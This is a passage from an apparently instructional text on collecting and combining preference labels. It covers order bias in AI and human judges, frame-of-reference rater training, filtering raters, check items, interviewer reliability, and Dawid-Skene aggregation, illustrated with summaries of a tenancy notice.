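Comparisons can also produce a winner when the difference between two responses is negligible. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models judged 29 pairs of good responses, 50 times per pair. The average scores for the two responses differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. The judges could answer "tie" but often chose a winner anyway, and on average 13.6% of their verdicts differed from their own majority verdict on the pair. About a third of the pairs got the same verdict every time, while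 for more than a quarter, over 20% of verdicts differed from the majority.

Yagubyan calculates that a team would need 11 repeated verdicts, on average, for their majority to match the majority of all 50 with 95% probability. Repeating the comparison is useful if one response is better. If the two are equally good, repetition only makes an arbitrary verdict more stable, and the team should record a tie.

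### Order bias

A comparison has to present one response before the other, and the order can affect the choice. In Anand's test, the same model's responses won 8.6 percentage points more often when AI judges saw them first. The median improvement in 53 published comparisons was 7.0 points, so a researcher who always put the new model first could report a typical improvement where none existed. Anand estimates that only about 16% of papers comparing models with AI judges controlled for order.

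Human raters may instead favor the second response. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) found that they preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Raters may have remembered the later response better. But the second response also had the higher helpfulness score more often, by a similar margin, so stronger models may have written more of the second responses.

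Showing each pair in both orders corrects for order effects. If 100 raters see response A first and 58% choose it, while another 100 see it second and 42% choose it, the average is 50%, so the raters as a group have no preference. A team that used only the first order would have reported a 58% preference for A.

An AI judge can compare the same two responses in both orders. Bansal and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5-Turbo and recorded the pair as equal when its choice changed after the swap. A person would probably remember their first answer, so it is better to show half the raters one order and half the other. Choosing the order at random for every pair has much the same effect over a large dataset, although any single label may still depend on the order.

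Subtracting an average bias from the results afterwards is a poor substitute for showing both orders, because the advantage of going first varied from model to model in Anand's test and reached 25 points for one of them. Showing both orders doesn't remove other kinds of bias, however. Tripathi and colleagues combined verdicts from both orders, and their judges were still swayed by assertive writing.

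### Scoring several at once

Raters can also see several items together and give each one a score. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, tested this format with GPT-5-mini as the judge. They had the model write job applications at five levels of quality. A separate run of the model then rated each application from 1 to 5, either alone or in a random group of three or five, without access to the intended level.

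Ratings were more spread out when applications were rated in groups. Groups of five were also rated more accurately, with an average error of about 0.53 points compared with 0.72 for single applications, but groups of three made little difference to accuracy. Rilke and Sliwka treated the level they had asked the model to write at as the correct answer, so this test depends on the model having written a bad application when told to.

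GPT-5-mini also rated the chief executives of large American companies, for whom there were no correct scores. Grouping spread these ratings out too, but the model still rarely gave low ones. Even when it rated executives in groups of five and was told to give the worst fifth a 1, it gave a 1 to only 0.8% of them. Group ratings were higher than single ratings for executives and lower for job applications, so a team can't assume that grouping will make an AI judge stricter.

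Scoring responses in groups lets raters compare them and still record an absolute level for each. But a response's score may then depend on the others in its group, as Thurstone's contrast effect would predict. Tripathi and colleagues found something similar when AI judges ranked three responses. Replacing one response reversed the order of the other two in 7% to 17% of cases. Teams should shuffle responses between groups so that none always appears with the same strong or weak one.

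### The tenancy notice in both formats

Raters might prefer response A when they score each response alone and response B when they compare the two, or the reverse. Suppose two raters first score each summary alone for how well it serves the tenant, and later see them side by side.

| Rater | Score for A | Score for B | Choice side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skims each summary | 3 | 4 | A |
| Checks each date and uses the accuracy anchors | 5 | 1 | B |

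The first rater doesn't open the notice while scoring. B's date of 31 May looks plausible, and its checklist seems worth an extra point. A rater who sees the summaries side by side can notice that A gives 30 April and B gives 31 May, so at least one must be wrong. That rater opens the notice and chooses A. Comparison helps because the summaries contradict each other, and it would not have helped if both had given 31 May.

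The second rater starts with the right answer. Scored alone, B gets a 1 for its wrong date, however good the rest of the summary is. The comparison has no such limit. A's two sentences look curt beside B's screenful of advice, and the rater decides that B is more useful overall despite the date. Tripathi and colleagues observed this kind of reversal in AI judges, but we don't know how often it happens to people who have already found the error.

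The safer format therefore depends on the task. Comparing two responses suits qualities that vary by degree, such as clarity, and errors that become obvious when the responses disagree. Scoring each response alone suits requirements that a response either meets or fails, especially when the more attractive response is the one that fails.

### Collecting both

Wang and colleagues collected both kinds of label from human raters. Each rater read a prompt and two responses and scored each response on the five qualities used in HelpSteer. The rater then chose one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and wrote a reason. The researchers left out a tie option because they wanted raters to look for small differences. Raters could instead choose a seventh option, "Neither response is valid", when both responses were so bad that choosing a winner was pointless.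 Three to five people labelled most pairs.

The two kinds of label agreed closely, with a correlation of .90 between the strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness scores. This may be partly because raters made the comparison just after giving the scores. The comparisons also added detail, since raters showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases where two responses had the same helpfulness score.

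Raters agreed moderately on the comparisons, with a weighted kappa of .489. Wang and colleagues then kept the three most similar labels for each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs on which even these differed widely, and dropped another 22% with no clear winner. Kappa rose to .878, as it was bound to once they had removed the labels that disagreed. The higher figure is little evidence of how well a new rater would agree with the rest.

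Wang and colleagues used both kinds of label by training a reward model to predict helpfulness scores and then training it further on the comparisons. In the second stage, they multiplied the usual training penalty by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference, so the model learned most from the clearest differences. The model reached 93.7% on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models give the better of two responses a higher score, compared with 93.0% for the best model trained only on scores and 92.7% for the best trained only on comparisons.

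The improvement is small, and RewardBench tests only whether a model can choose between responses. Nothing in the second stage of training keeps the reward model's output on the original helpfulness scale. A developer that also wants to know whether the better response is good enough should keep a separate model trained on the absolute scores. The developer should also keep the "neither response is valid" labels, which Wang and colleagues left out of their preference data. If an annotator had to compare response B with response D, that label would be the only correct answer.

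## Training, testing and removing raters

Raters still have to decide what counts as good, whichever format a team chooses. Two people can read the same anchor and apply it differently, and a careless rater can pick one of two responses without reading either. Employers try to fix this by training raters. Labelling companies also test raters and remove those who do badly. Researchers have studied training fairly thoroughly, at least in performance appraisal, but have studied testing and removal much less. Some of the agreement figures reported for these practices would rise even if the labels got no better.

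### Training against rating errors

Early courses mostly taught raters to recognise typical faults in ratings. In this kind of course, called rater-error training, a trainer explains leniency and the halo effect, shows examples of scores with these faults, and asks raters to avoid them. Scores given after the training show fewer signs of leniency and halo.

But raters don't learn from this training which scores are correct. Suppose response A, the short summary with the right date, deserves a 5 for accuracy and a 5 for clarity. A rater who has just learned to distrust high marks and matching scores might give it a 4 and a 3. These ratings would look less lenient and less affected by halo, but both would be less accurate.

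Borman tested for this in *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1979), using a course that had already reduced rating errors. College students watched short videos of actors following scripts, so the researchers knew roughly how good each performance was meant to be. The course had almost no effect on accuracy, though an employer who checked only for leniency and halo would have thought it a success. Experiments published in 1975 and 1984 also found little effect on accuracy.

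### Frame-of-reference training, step by step

In 1981 Bernardin and Buckley proposed an alternative, frame-of-reference training, which teaches raters a shared standard through practice ratings and feedback. A labelling team could run a session on the landlord's notice like this:

1. Define the qualities. The trainer reads out the definition of accuracy and the anchors on the scale, and explains that the tenant may rely on the summary alone.
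2. Show examples at each level. Raters see a summary that scores 5, one that scores 3 and one that scores 1, and the trainer points to the words that determine each score.
3. Collect practice ratings. Everyone scores a new response that is good in some ways and bad in others, such as response B, which has a useful checklist and the wrong date.
4. Compare the ratings with expert scores. The trainer writes everyone's scores on a board, next to the scores that experts have agreed on.
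5. Give feedback. One rater gave B a 3 for accuracy because most of it is correct. The trainer explains that the experts gave it a 1 because a tenant who followed it would still be in the flat on 1 May.

The group then repeats the last three steps with other responses. In experiments, the whole session often takes less than an hour.

*Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1977) had fourteen experts rate videotaped performances in two jobs. The experts agreed very closely, with a median correlation of .97, and the study used their average ratings as the "true scores" for assessing the ratings of 146 students. Experts on model responses may agree much less. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional support from AI models on three qualities. Their agreement was .80 for soothing, .69 for helping someone see a situation differently, and only .40 for endorsing what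 the person had said, with a confidence interval from .04 to .64. Training raters to match the average of those endorsement scores would teach them a standard on which the experts themselves agreed little.

### What the training improves

Woehr and Huffcutt's 1994 meta-analysis, *Rater training for performance appraisal*, compared how four kinds of training, including error training and frame-of-reference training, affect halo, leniency, rating accuracy and observational accuracy. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated that analysis with more than four times as many studies and confirmed that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate. The size of the improvement depends on how researchers measure accuracy.

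Suppose experts score three summaries 5, 3 and 2. One rater gives them 4, 2 and 1, and another gives them 5, 2 and 3. The first rater's correlation with the experts is 1, because correlation ignores severity. The second rater's scores are closer to the experts' on average, but they reverse the order of the last two summaries, so the correlation is .79. Roch and colleagues found that training seemed to improve a correlational measure most, along with how accurately raters noticed and remembered behaviour. This is encouraging for preference labelling, because excessive severity does little harm there, while reversing the order produces a wrong label.

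Four experiments at three American universities show in more detail where the improvement occurs. Of the 471 students who took part, 302 had a 45-minute frame-of-reference session. The other 169 heard the same definitions and watched a general video about appraisal. Everyone then rated two executives on video, one of whom experienced assessors had judged weak and the other strong. The difference between the two executives accounted for 54.6% of the variance in scores among the trained students, compared with 33.5% among the others. Disagreement among students about the size of that difference accounted for 13.0% of the variance in the trained group and 22.8% in the other group.

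Nearly all of this difference came from ratings of the weak executive. Both groups gave the strong executive similar scores, but untrained students rated the weak one higher on five of six scales. A labelling team should therefore include plenty of faulty responses in training, particularly ones whose faults are easy to miss. However, the experiments used only two videos, and practice alone might explain the difference because the untrained students had no practice video.

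*Rater training*, a controlled experiment in the *International Journal of Selection and Assessment*, separated the effects of instruction, practice and feedback. Repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on those ratings improved it further. The instruction made raters agree more with one another but no more accurate than a carefully designed comparison group. A team with an hour for training should probably spend most of it on practice and feedback. Measuring only agreement would have made the instruction look like the effective part of the training.

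A company with a thousand labellers may struggle to train them all in small groups, but two findings suggest cheaper options. In two small experiments, with 58 students and 45 people from the workforce, fairly general training materials improved accuracy. Participants rated twice before the training, which let the researchers separate its effect from the effect of practice. In a laboratory study, researchers instead built the shared standard into the rating form, and raters who used the form were about as accurate as raters who had taken the course.

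### Training in labelling projects

Labelling projects often use parts of this method, usually without a comparison group. For *TOFUEVAL*, Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024) hired professional linguistic annotators to judge summaries of interviews and council meetings. The annotators attended a practice session and then completed several pilot rounds, with two people judging each item. After each round, the researchers gave each annotator individual feedback and revised the guidelines. They report that kappa across three kinds of judgement increased from 0.1 to 0.3 after additional training.

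Agreement on whether a sentence was factually consistent with its source still reached only .42 for interviews and .34 for meetings. The annotators had to explain every error they reported, so the researchers could see why agreement was low. Some had marked true sentences as errors because the summary was incomplete or off topic. The researchers then reviewed the explanations and corrected the labels by removing these false alarms.

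They had no such explanations for relevance, which annotators scored from 1 to 5. After several rounds of feedback, agreement was still poor, so the researchers merged scores of 1 and 2 into one group and 3 to 5 into another. Even then, kappa was only .25 for interviews and .37 for meetings. Merging also meant that a summary that was half off-topic counted the same as one that was entirely on-topic.

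More recent projects have had mixed results. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), trainee linguists spent a semester learning to label evaluative language, with homework and group discussions. Their agreement remained too low for the labels to be used to train a classifier, and a language model was more accurate than the trainees. The guidelines had not made clear whether to label only explicit evaluations or implied ones too, and the researchers couldn't tell which the trainees had been looking for. More training of the same kind would not have fixed that. *Thomson* (2026) recommends checking draft guidelines for gaps before spending experts' time on calibration. This seems sensible, though the check will find only the kinds of gap its checklist covers.

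A better test of training compares raters' scores with an expert standard before and after the training. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues, 2026) did this with seven graduate students in clinical psychology. The students judged whether AI models' replies in counselling conversations might encourage people to depend on the model. Three experts wrote the scales and agreed on the correct scores. Each student independently made about 400 judgements, attended a workshop on the disagreements, and then made another 400 on a different set of conversations.

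After the workshop, six of the seven students' agreement with the experts rose by between 0.8 and 7.8 percentage points. The seventh student's agreement fell from 69.9% to 69.0%, and the researchers left that student out of the final group. Average agreement for all seven rose from 73.6% to 77.4%, and removing the seventh student raised it to 78.8%. So about 3.8 points of the total rise came from the students' improvement, and 1.4 came from removing one student.

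The workshop is one plausible cause of the 3.8-point gain. But the second set of conversations may have been easier, and the students had already practised on 400 judgements. The two largest gains also came from students who had started near the bottom, and low scores tend to rise on a second attempt anyway. A second group that made both sets of judgements without a workshop would have helped show how much of the gain came from the workshop. Onboarding and workshops cost about $1,500 of the $10,528 the project spent on human evaluation, so the training would be good value even if it caused only part of the gain.

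*Ask or Answer* (2026) describes a smaller version, in which three doctoral students practised on ten samples and then discussed their largest disagreements with a domain expert. Their chance-corrected agreement was .63 to .78. This is respectable, but without a figure from before the training, we can't tell whether the training worked or the students already agreed.

Low agreement after calibration can be equally hard to interpret. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026), three raters attended a calibration meeting and then used anchored scales to score 209 recorded conversations, most of them with a customer-support voice agent, on eight qualities. Chance-corrected agreement was close to zero on all eight. The researchers attribute this to most scores being near the top of the scale, which left little variation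 to agree about.

That explanation is partly right. On ordinary conversations, the average correlation between raters on audio clarity was only .07. It rose to .47 when the researchers included 57 clips with added faults such as noise and distortion, so the raters could evidently recognise bad audio. But one rater's average for clarity was 3.66 and another's was 4.78, so the meeting hadn't given them a common standard. A team can often correct for a difference like that statistically, which is better than removing a rater who is severe but consistent.

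### Removing raters and disputed labels

The quickest way to raise agreement is to remove whatever lowers it. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, used about 1,000 raters, who scored responses on the same five qualities as in HelpSteer. Early in the project, weighted kappa for helpfulness was .465. The researchers then made several changes:

- They clarified the guidelines for awkward cases, such as how to judge helpfulness when the prompt is unclear.
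- When three raters' helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, they added two raters and kept the three sets of scores that agreed most.
- Their supplier had people review each rating at least twice, and removed ratings from anyone it distrusted or who consistently disagreed with others.

Kappa rose to .706. The researchers then dropped the roughly 10% of samples on which raters still differed by more than two points, and kappa rose to .791. In total, they excluded about half of the ratings they collected.

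Clearer guidelines probably improved the ratings, but we can't tell by how much from the rise in kappa. As with the filtered comparisons in the previous section, keeping only the most similar labels raises agreement by itself. When five people choose between two responses, at least three must make the same choice, so a team that kept the three most similar labels would get perfect agreement even if all five people had tossed coins. Scores on a five-point scale don't guarantee three matching labels, but keeping the closest three still raises agreement.

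The reward models are better evidence that the data was good. A model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on RewardBench, compared with 66.1% for the same base model trained on the original HelpSteer. But HelpSteer2 also had different prompts, responses from stronger models and several raters per response, so this comparison doesn't show how much the removals contributed.

Removing dissenters can also preserve the majority's mistakes. Suppose five raters each compare ten pairs of summaries. On six pairs, everyone chooses the better summary. On two, everyone chooses the worse one because nobody spots a mistake about housing law. On the last two, the longer summary has the wrong date. Three raters skim and choose it, while two check the date and choose the other. The team uses the majority's choice as the label.

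| What the team does | Average agreement between two raters | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 88% | 6 of 10 |
| Removes the two raters who disagree with the majority | 100% | 6 of 10 |
| Removes the two disputed pairs | 100% | 6 of 8 |
| Asks the raters why they disagreed, and all five check the dates | 100% | 8 of 10 |

Removing the two raters changes no labels, and the team loses the only people who check dates, so it will do worse on future pairs of this kind. Removing the two disputed pairs gets rid of two wrong labels without correcting them, and leaves the data with no examples from which a model could learn that a wrong date matters. Only asking the raters produces new correct labels. None of these methods finds the two mistakes about housing law, because all five raters agreed on them.

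Raters who answer at random need to be removed because they disagree with everyone and add only noise. But agreement with other raters can't distinguish them from the most careful reader, or from someone with a different but genuine preference. Badawi and colleagues used a better criterion, comparing students with experts. An even better one is accuracy on questions whose answers the team can prove.

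### Qualification tests and hidden checks

Many projects test people before hiring them. For *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for native English speakers with a degree and an approval rating above 99% on earlier online work. They gave each of 50 candidates ten pairs of easily distinguishable responses. Candidates had to label at least nine pairs correctly to qualify, and the researchers recruited 16 people.

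On a ten-question test with two options per question, someone who guesses has about a 1% chance of getting nine or more right. A candidate who is right 80% of the time has a 38% chance, and one who is right 90% of the time has a 74% chance. So a short test is very good at excluding people who don't read the questions, but much worse at separating moderately accurate raters from highly accurate ones.

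An entry test also tests only what its questions cover. When the 16 recruits labelled real pairs, they matched the most common choice of three colleagues 67% of the time on average, and 59.5% of the time on open questions. They could also choose a tie, so these aren't quite rates of agreement on a two-way choice, but they are well below the nine in ten needed to pass the test. Real pairs are often closer in quality, so the lower agreement doesn't mean the recruits had become careless. A team that needs raters who notice wrong dates should include test pairs in which the more attractive response contains one. Even then, people contradict themselves on later items in ways that no entry test can predict.

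Hidden check items let the team keep testing raters during ordinary work. These are pairs whose answers the team already knows, mixed in without telling raters which ones they are. The team keeps a running score for each rater, but here too, small numbers can mislead. Suppose the team gives each rater 20 check items and removes anyone with fewer than 15 right. A rater who is right 85% of the time in the long run has about a 7% chance of being removed through bad luck, while one who is right only 65% of the time has about a one in four chance of passing. It would be fairer to give low scorers more check items than to remove them on that score alone.

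The answers to check items also have to be based on something other than majority opinion. If the team took them from an earlier majority vote, the two raters who checked dates in the example above would fail. "Which summary gives the date in the notice?" is a good check item, unlike "Which summary is kinder?", because anyone can open the notice and look. However, provable questions test attention and factual care more than taste, so a rater can pass all of them and still have unusual ideas about tone.

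Teams commonly use check items to identify poor raters, but could also use them for training. A rater who gets one wrong could immediately see the correct answer and the reason for it. This would give raters the kind of practice with feedback that improved accuracy in *Rater training*. The team would then need new check items, since raters would recognise the old ones.

### Drift and fatigue

A rater who passes every test in the first week may be using a different standard by the fourth. Tang and colleagues saw a similar shift within single tasks. When annotators scored how complete each summary was from 1 to 5, the order of the summaries affected what they thought a complete summary should include, and they kept having to change earlier scores. The researchers solved this by having each annotator list the key points from the source first, then check every summary against the list. For the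 landlord's notice, a rater would write down "the tenancy is ending" and "30 April" before opening either response.

Longer-term drift is harder to detect because the responses being rated also change. If scores rise over a month, the raters may have become more lenient or the model may have improved. A team can tell these apart by having raters score some of the same responses again at intervals long enough that they don't remember their earlier scores. Sayyad and colleagues argue that AI judges have an advantage here because they don't have moods or get tired, although the researchers didn't measure human fatigue. AI judges can still change abruptly when a team updates the model they run on. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the new judge gave markedly lower scores on several qualities.

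Drift would be more serious if it affected many raters at once and in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that this could happen to people who work under prolonged stress, for example from reading conversations about abuse and self-harm all day. They hypothesize that such raters come to prefer responses that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation. Models trained on their choices might then respond that way to people in distress.

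Suppose strain affects 20% of labels and, in those labels, raises the chance of choosing the more validating response by 15 percentage points. Across all labels, that response gains 0.20 × 15, or 3 points, so an even split becomes 53% to 47%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would average out random mistakes but not this shift. The shift might also be hard to measure precisely, because raters who share an employer and a workload may react similarly. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within groups is .1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters (1,000 / (1 + 199 × .1)).

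Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose all of these numbers for illustration. Nobody has measured the correlation among preference raters, and most of the evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, not from comparing responses. They offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. One prediction is that raters' preference for validating responses rises steadily with the amount of distressing material they have read. Only companies with records of individual raters could test that. Outsiders could test other predictions, for example by checking whether a model's extra warmth appears mainly in answers about trauma and loneliness or equally in answers to neutral questions. Even a positive result from that test would be ambiguous, because a developer might have made the model warmer on purpose.

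A labelling company could start by testing the hypothesis on its own records, checking whether raters' choices shift during long sessions or as the share of distressing prompts rises. The records would need to show who made each label, when, and how many distressing prompts that person had recently seen. The company would also need to allow for changes in topic, model and rubric.

Repeated pairs would help here too, if the company chose them carefully. Suppose raters prefer response A in the morning but, after an afternoon of conversations about self-harm, prefer response B, which includes kind words about moving house. Distress may have made them value kindness more, or they may have been too tired to check the date. A better test would be a pair in which both summaries give 30 April but only one is sympathetic.

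## Independent scores and how to combine them

Having several raters judge the same response gives a team some protection against one who is tired, distressed or careless. This works only if the raters make different mistakes, and the team still has to combine their scores. Employers have the same two problems when more than one interviewer meets an applicant.

### One interview or several

*Employment Interview Reliability* (2013), a meta-analysis by Huffcutt and colleagues, pooled 125 reliability figures covering 32,428 people. The average reliability was .74 when interviewers sat on the same panel and .44 when they met the applicant separately.

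The figures differ because they count different errors. Suppose someone applying to the tenants' advice line has slept badly and mishears a question about appeals. The mishearing is random response error, a slip that might not have happened a minute later. The tiredness is transient error, which affects the whole occasion. Conspect error occurs when interviewers hear the same answer and judge it differently. Panel members all see the tired applicant mishear the question, so they all mark the answer down. If a second interviewer meets the applicant a week later instead, the tiredness has probably gone and the scores differ. Comparing scores from separate interviews therefore captures all three kinds of error, while comparing scores within a panel captures only conspect error.

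An employer wants to know how the applicant will work on ordinary days, so .44 is the better figure to use. The panel figure would put the ceiling on validity at .86 (√.74) instead of .66 (√.44).

Separate interviewers may also ask different questions, which would explain part of the gap. Conway, Jako and Goodman (1995) found that standardising the questions mattered more for reliability in separate interviews than in panels. But Huffcutt and colleagues found that even highly structured interviews were less reliable than expected when different people conducted them, so different questions probably don't explain the whole gap.

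The choice of reliability figure also affects the dispute about whether structure helps. In their range correction, Oh and colleagues used reliabilities of .71 and .84, which are close to the panel figure. With .44, their formula has no solution, because random error alone would keep the spread of scores at 75% of its original size (√.56), above the 68% they assumed.

Raters who score the same response are like a panel. If ten housing advisers agree that response A gives the right date, that settles the question for response A, but the model may give a different date the next time someone pastes in the notice. Suppose the model gets the date right in 70% of its summaries. Ten careful raters who read the same summary will all agree, but there is a 30% chance that they will agree it is wrong. A single careful rater would learn much more about the model by reading ten summaries.

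### What another rater adds

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average of *k* raters' scores from the reliability *r* of a single rater:

reliability of the average = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = .44 between separate interviewers, their combined score has a reliability of .61 for two interviewers, .70 for three, and .76 for four. Each extra interviewer raises reliability by less than the one before.

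This helps to explain why three or four averaged unstructured interviews matched one structured interview in Schmidt and Zimmerman's 2004 study. Conway and colleagues, as reported by Judge, Higgins and Cable, found average reliabilities of .59 for highly structured individual interviews and .37 for unstructured ones. By the formula, averaging two unstructured interviews gives a reliability of .54 and averaging three gives .64, so if only reliability mattered, two or three would match one structured interview. The number in the study was slightly higher, perhaps because structure had some further benefit, such as better questions, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

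A very large panel can make poor individual raters look excellent as a group. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained raters scored 140 samples of second-language speech. Any two raters' scores correlated at only .40 on average, but the average of all 80 had a reliability of about .98. Another 80 raters with similar training would therefore produce almost the same averages, but those averages could reflect a prejudice about accents that both panels share.

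Spearman-Brown counts anything raters share as real, including shared mistakes. Suppose that .30 of the .44 reflects applicants' actual ability, and the other .14 comes from an error all the interviewers make, such as scoring confident speakers too high. The remaining .56 is individual error, which averaging reduces. The correlation between the average score and actual ability is then

√(.30 / (.44 + .56/*k*))

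| Interviewers | Reliability by Spearman-Brown | Correlation with ability, no shared error | Correlation with ability, shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .44 | .66 | .55 |
| 3 | .70 | .84 | .69 |
| 4 | .76 | .87 | .72 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 1.00 | .83 |

An employer who looked only at the second column could not tell which of the last two applied. If all its raters skim, a labelling team would do better to replace some of them than to hire more.

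### Scoring before discussion

Discussion can turn individual errors into shared ones. Suppose three raters meet to score the tenancy summaries, and the first to speak praises response B for being thorough. The other two haven't opened the notice, so they defer to the first and raise their scores for B. The team now has three scores that agree closely but reflect little more than the first speaker's opinion. If everyone had recorded a score before the meeting, the team would at least know that two raters had been less impressed.

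After raters record their scores, discussion can bring out evidence that averaging would miss. For example, a rater who opened the notice can show the others that the date is 30 April. Discussion is less useful when raters differ only about whether a checklist is worth having, because the more senior or stubborn rater may prevail without offering any evidence.

Some labelling projects make discussion part of the method. For *EditScore* (2025), which tests reward models for image editing, two experts discussed each item and agreed on a ranking. A single pair's rankings matched the full pool's majority vote more than 97% of the time. That supports using two people instead of a whole pool, but the experts all worked in generative AI and may have shared tastes. The figure also doesn't separate the effect of discussion from the effect of using two experts.

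*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists as an open question whether discussing preferences before rating improves the trained model. It notes that discussion can greatly affect a group's accuracy. A team could gather its own evidence by keeping the scores from before and after discussion and checking which were more accurate on items with known answers.

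### Formulas and overall impressions

Several interviewers can agree on a final score through discussion, or they can calculate it from their ratings with a fixed rule such as an average. Psychologists call the second method mechanical combination. Conway and colleagues examined 111 reliability figures and found that multiple ratings were useful when interviewers combined them mechanically, but found no evidence that they helped when interviewers combined them by judgement. In a separate analysis of interview validity, *An empirical investigation of the relationship between multidimensional degree of structure* (Huffcutt, 1992) also found better results for mechanical combination, and for using the same interviewers for every applicant.

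The question also arises when one person has several kinds of evidence about an applicant. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) gathered 25 samples from 17 studies in which a formula and a human judge each combined information about the same kind of people. The table gives the average correlation with each outcome.

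| Outcome | Formula | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Promotion | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in job training | .31 | .16 |
| Grade average | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic results | .47 | .46 |

In predicting job performance, the formula beats the judges by about as much as a good structured interview beats a rather poor one. Given two employees, the formula would pick the better performer 64.5% of the time and the judges 59%.

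The judges often had more information than the formula. In a 1988 study of 141 people, assessors watched candidates do a series of exercises, saw their ability test scores, and reached a group judgement that correlated .16 with later job performance. The sum of the exercise scores, without the ability tests, correlated .28. Discussion evidently didn't make the assessors' judgement as accurate as the sum.

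Kuncel and colleagues attribute this to people weighting evidence inconsistently. An assessor may weight past achievements heavily for one candidate and manner heavily for the next. Some of these changes could reflect real insight, but in studies of such judgements they mostly add noise. A formula that copies a judge's own average weights usually predicts better than the judge because it applies those weights every time.

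The size of the advantage is uncertain. Only nine of the samples concerned job performance. Some of the formulas had weights fitted to the same people they were predicting, which exaggerates their accuracy. With the strictest adjustment for this, the advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) covered health and behaviour more widely and found an average advantage of about 10% for formulas. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies. A formula is therefore a sensible default, though it often makes little difference.

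A labeller who chooses between responses A and B combines the evidence by judgement, while one who fills in the tenancy rubric leaves that to a formula, which always subtracts 8 points for a wrong date. The team still has to choose the weights. Employers can fit them to job performance, but a labelling team has nothing comparable, so it would need to ask several experts and average their answers. Kuncel and colleagues recommend this when data is scarce, and add that moderate changes in weights rarely make a formula's predictions much worse. That holds across a whole group of applicants, but for one pair of responses the weights can change the result, as they did when equal weights turned A's lead over B into a tie.

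### Majority vote, averaging and the Dawid-Skene method

Suppose three raters compare three pairs of summaries. A score of +3 means that A is much better, and −3 means that B is much better. Rater 1 checks the facts carefully and the other two are less accurate, but the team doesn't know this yet.

| Pair | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Majority vote | Average | Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
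| First | +3 | −1 | −1 | B | A (+0.33) | A (78%) |
| Second | +1 | −2 | −2 | B | B (−1) | A (78%) |
| Third | −1 | +3 | −1 | B | A (+0.33) | B (95%) |

Majority vote ignores how strongly each rater prefers a response. Averaging includes that strength, so one rater with a strong preference can outweigh two with mild opposing ones. This is useful on the first pair if rater 1 gave a +3 because B has the wrong date. On the third pair, though, rater 2's extreme score may only reflect a habit of using the ends of the scale.

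The last column uses a method that the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979 for cases where doctors recorded different answers about the same patients. It gives more weight to raters who seem more accurate, and can estimate their accuracy without any known correct answers. A common version starts with the majority vote, scores each rater against it, recalculates the answers with more weight on the better raters, and repeats until the results stop changing.

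Agreement between raters contains enough information for this. Suppose that over several hundred pairs, rater 1 agrees with each of the others 68% of the time, while raters 2 and 3 agree with each other 58% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, then for any two raters

2 × agreement − 1 = (2 × first rater's accuracy − 1) × (2 × second rater's accuracy − 1)

The left-hand sides are .36, .36 and .16. If every rater does better than guessing, the only solution is an accuracy of 95% for rater 1 and 70% for each of the others. On the first pair, rater 1's choice of A gives odds of 95 to 5 in favour of A, and each of the other choices gives odds of 70 to 30 against it. The combined odds are 19 × 3/7 × 3/7, or about 3.5 to 1, which is a 78% chance that A is better.

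This estimate is badly wrong if raters 2 and 3 share their mistakes. Suppose their accuracy is still 70%, but both are swayed by length, so they agree with each other 90% of the time. Rater 1 still agrees with each of them 68% of the time. The same equations now give estimated accuracies of about 95% for the two skimmers and 70% for the rater who checks facts, so the method will choose the skimmers' answer over rater 1's. A few dozen hidden check items would expose the error. The method also assumes that each pair has one correct answer, which may be false when raters want different things.

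When many raters are about equally good, weighting their labels changes little. In a simulation in *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024), five labels per item gave an error rate of 0.86% with a plain majority vote and 0.83% with a weighted one, a difference within the margin of error. Weighting is more likely to be worth the effort when a team has two or three labels per item and raters of very different quality.

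### Spending 3,000 labels on an evaluation

A team with a budget for 3,000 labels could collect one label on each of 3,000 items or three on each of 1,000. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that one label per item is better for finding the more accurate of two classifiers (programs that sort items into two categories), provided the budget is large enough. An AI judge that picks the better of two responses is such a classifier.

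Suppose one AI judge is right on 80% of pairs, another is right on 83%, and each human label is right 75% of the time. If all mistakes are independent, as Dorner and Hardt assume in their simplest case, the majority of three human labels is right 84% of the time.

| | 3,000 pairs, one label each | 1,000 pairs, three labels each |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the final labels | 75% | 84% |
| Better judge's expected lead | 45 pairs | 21 pairs |
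| Typical variation in the lead by chance | 30 pairs | 17 pairs |
| Chance of identifying the better judge | 93% | 88% |

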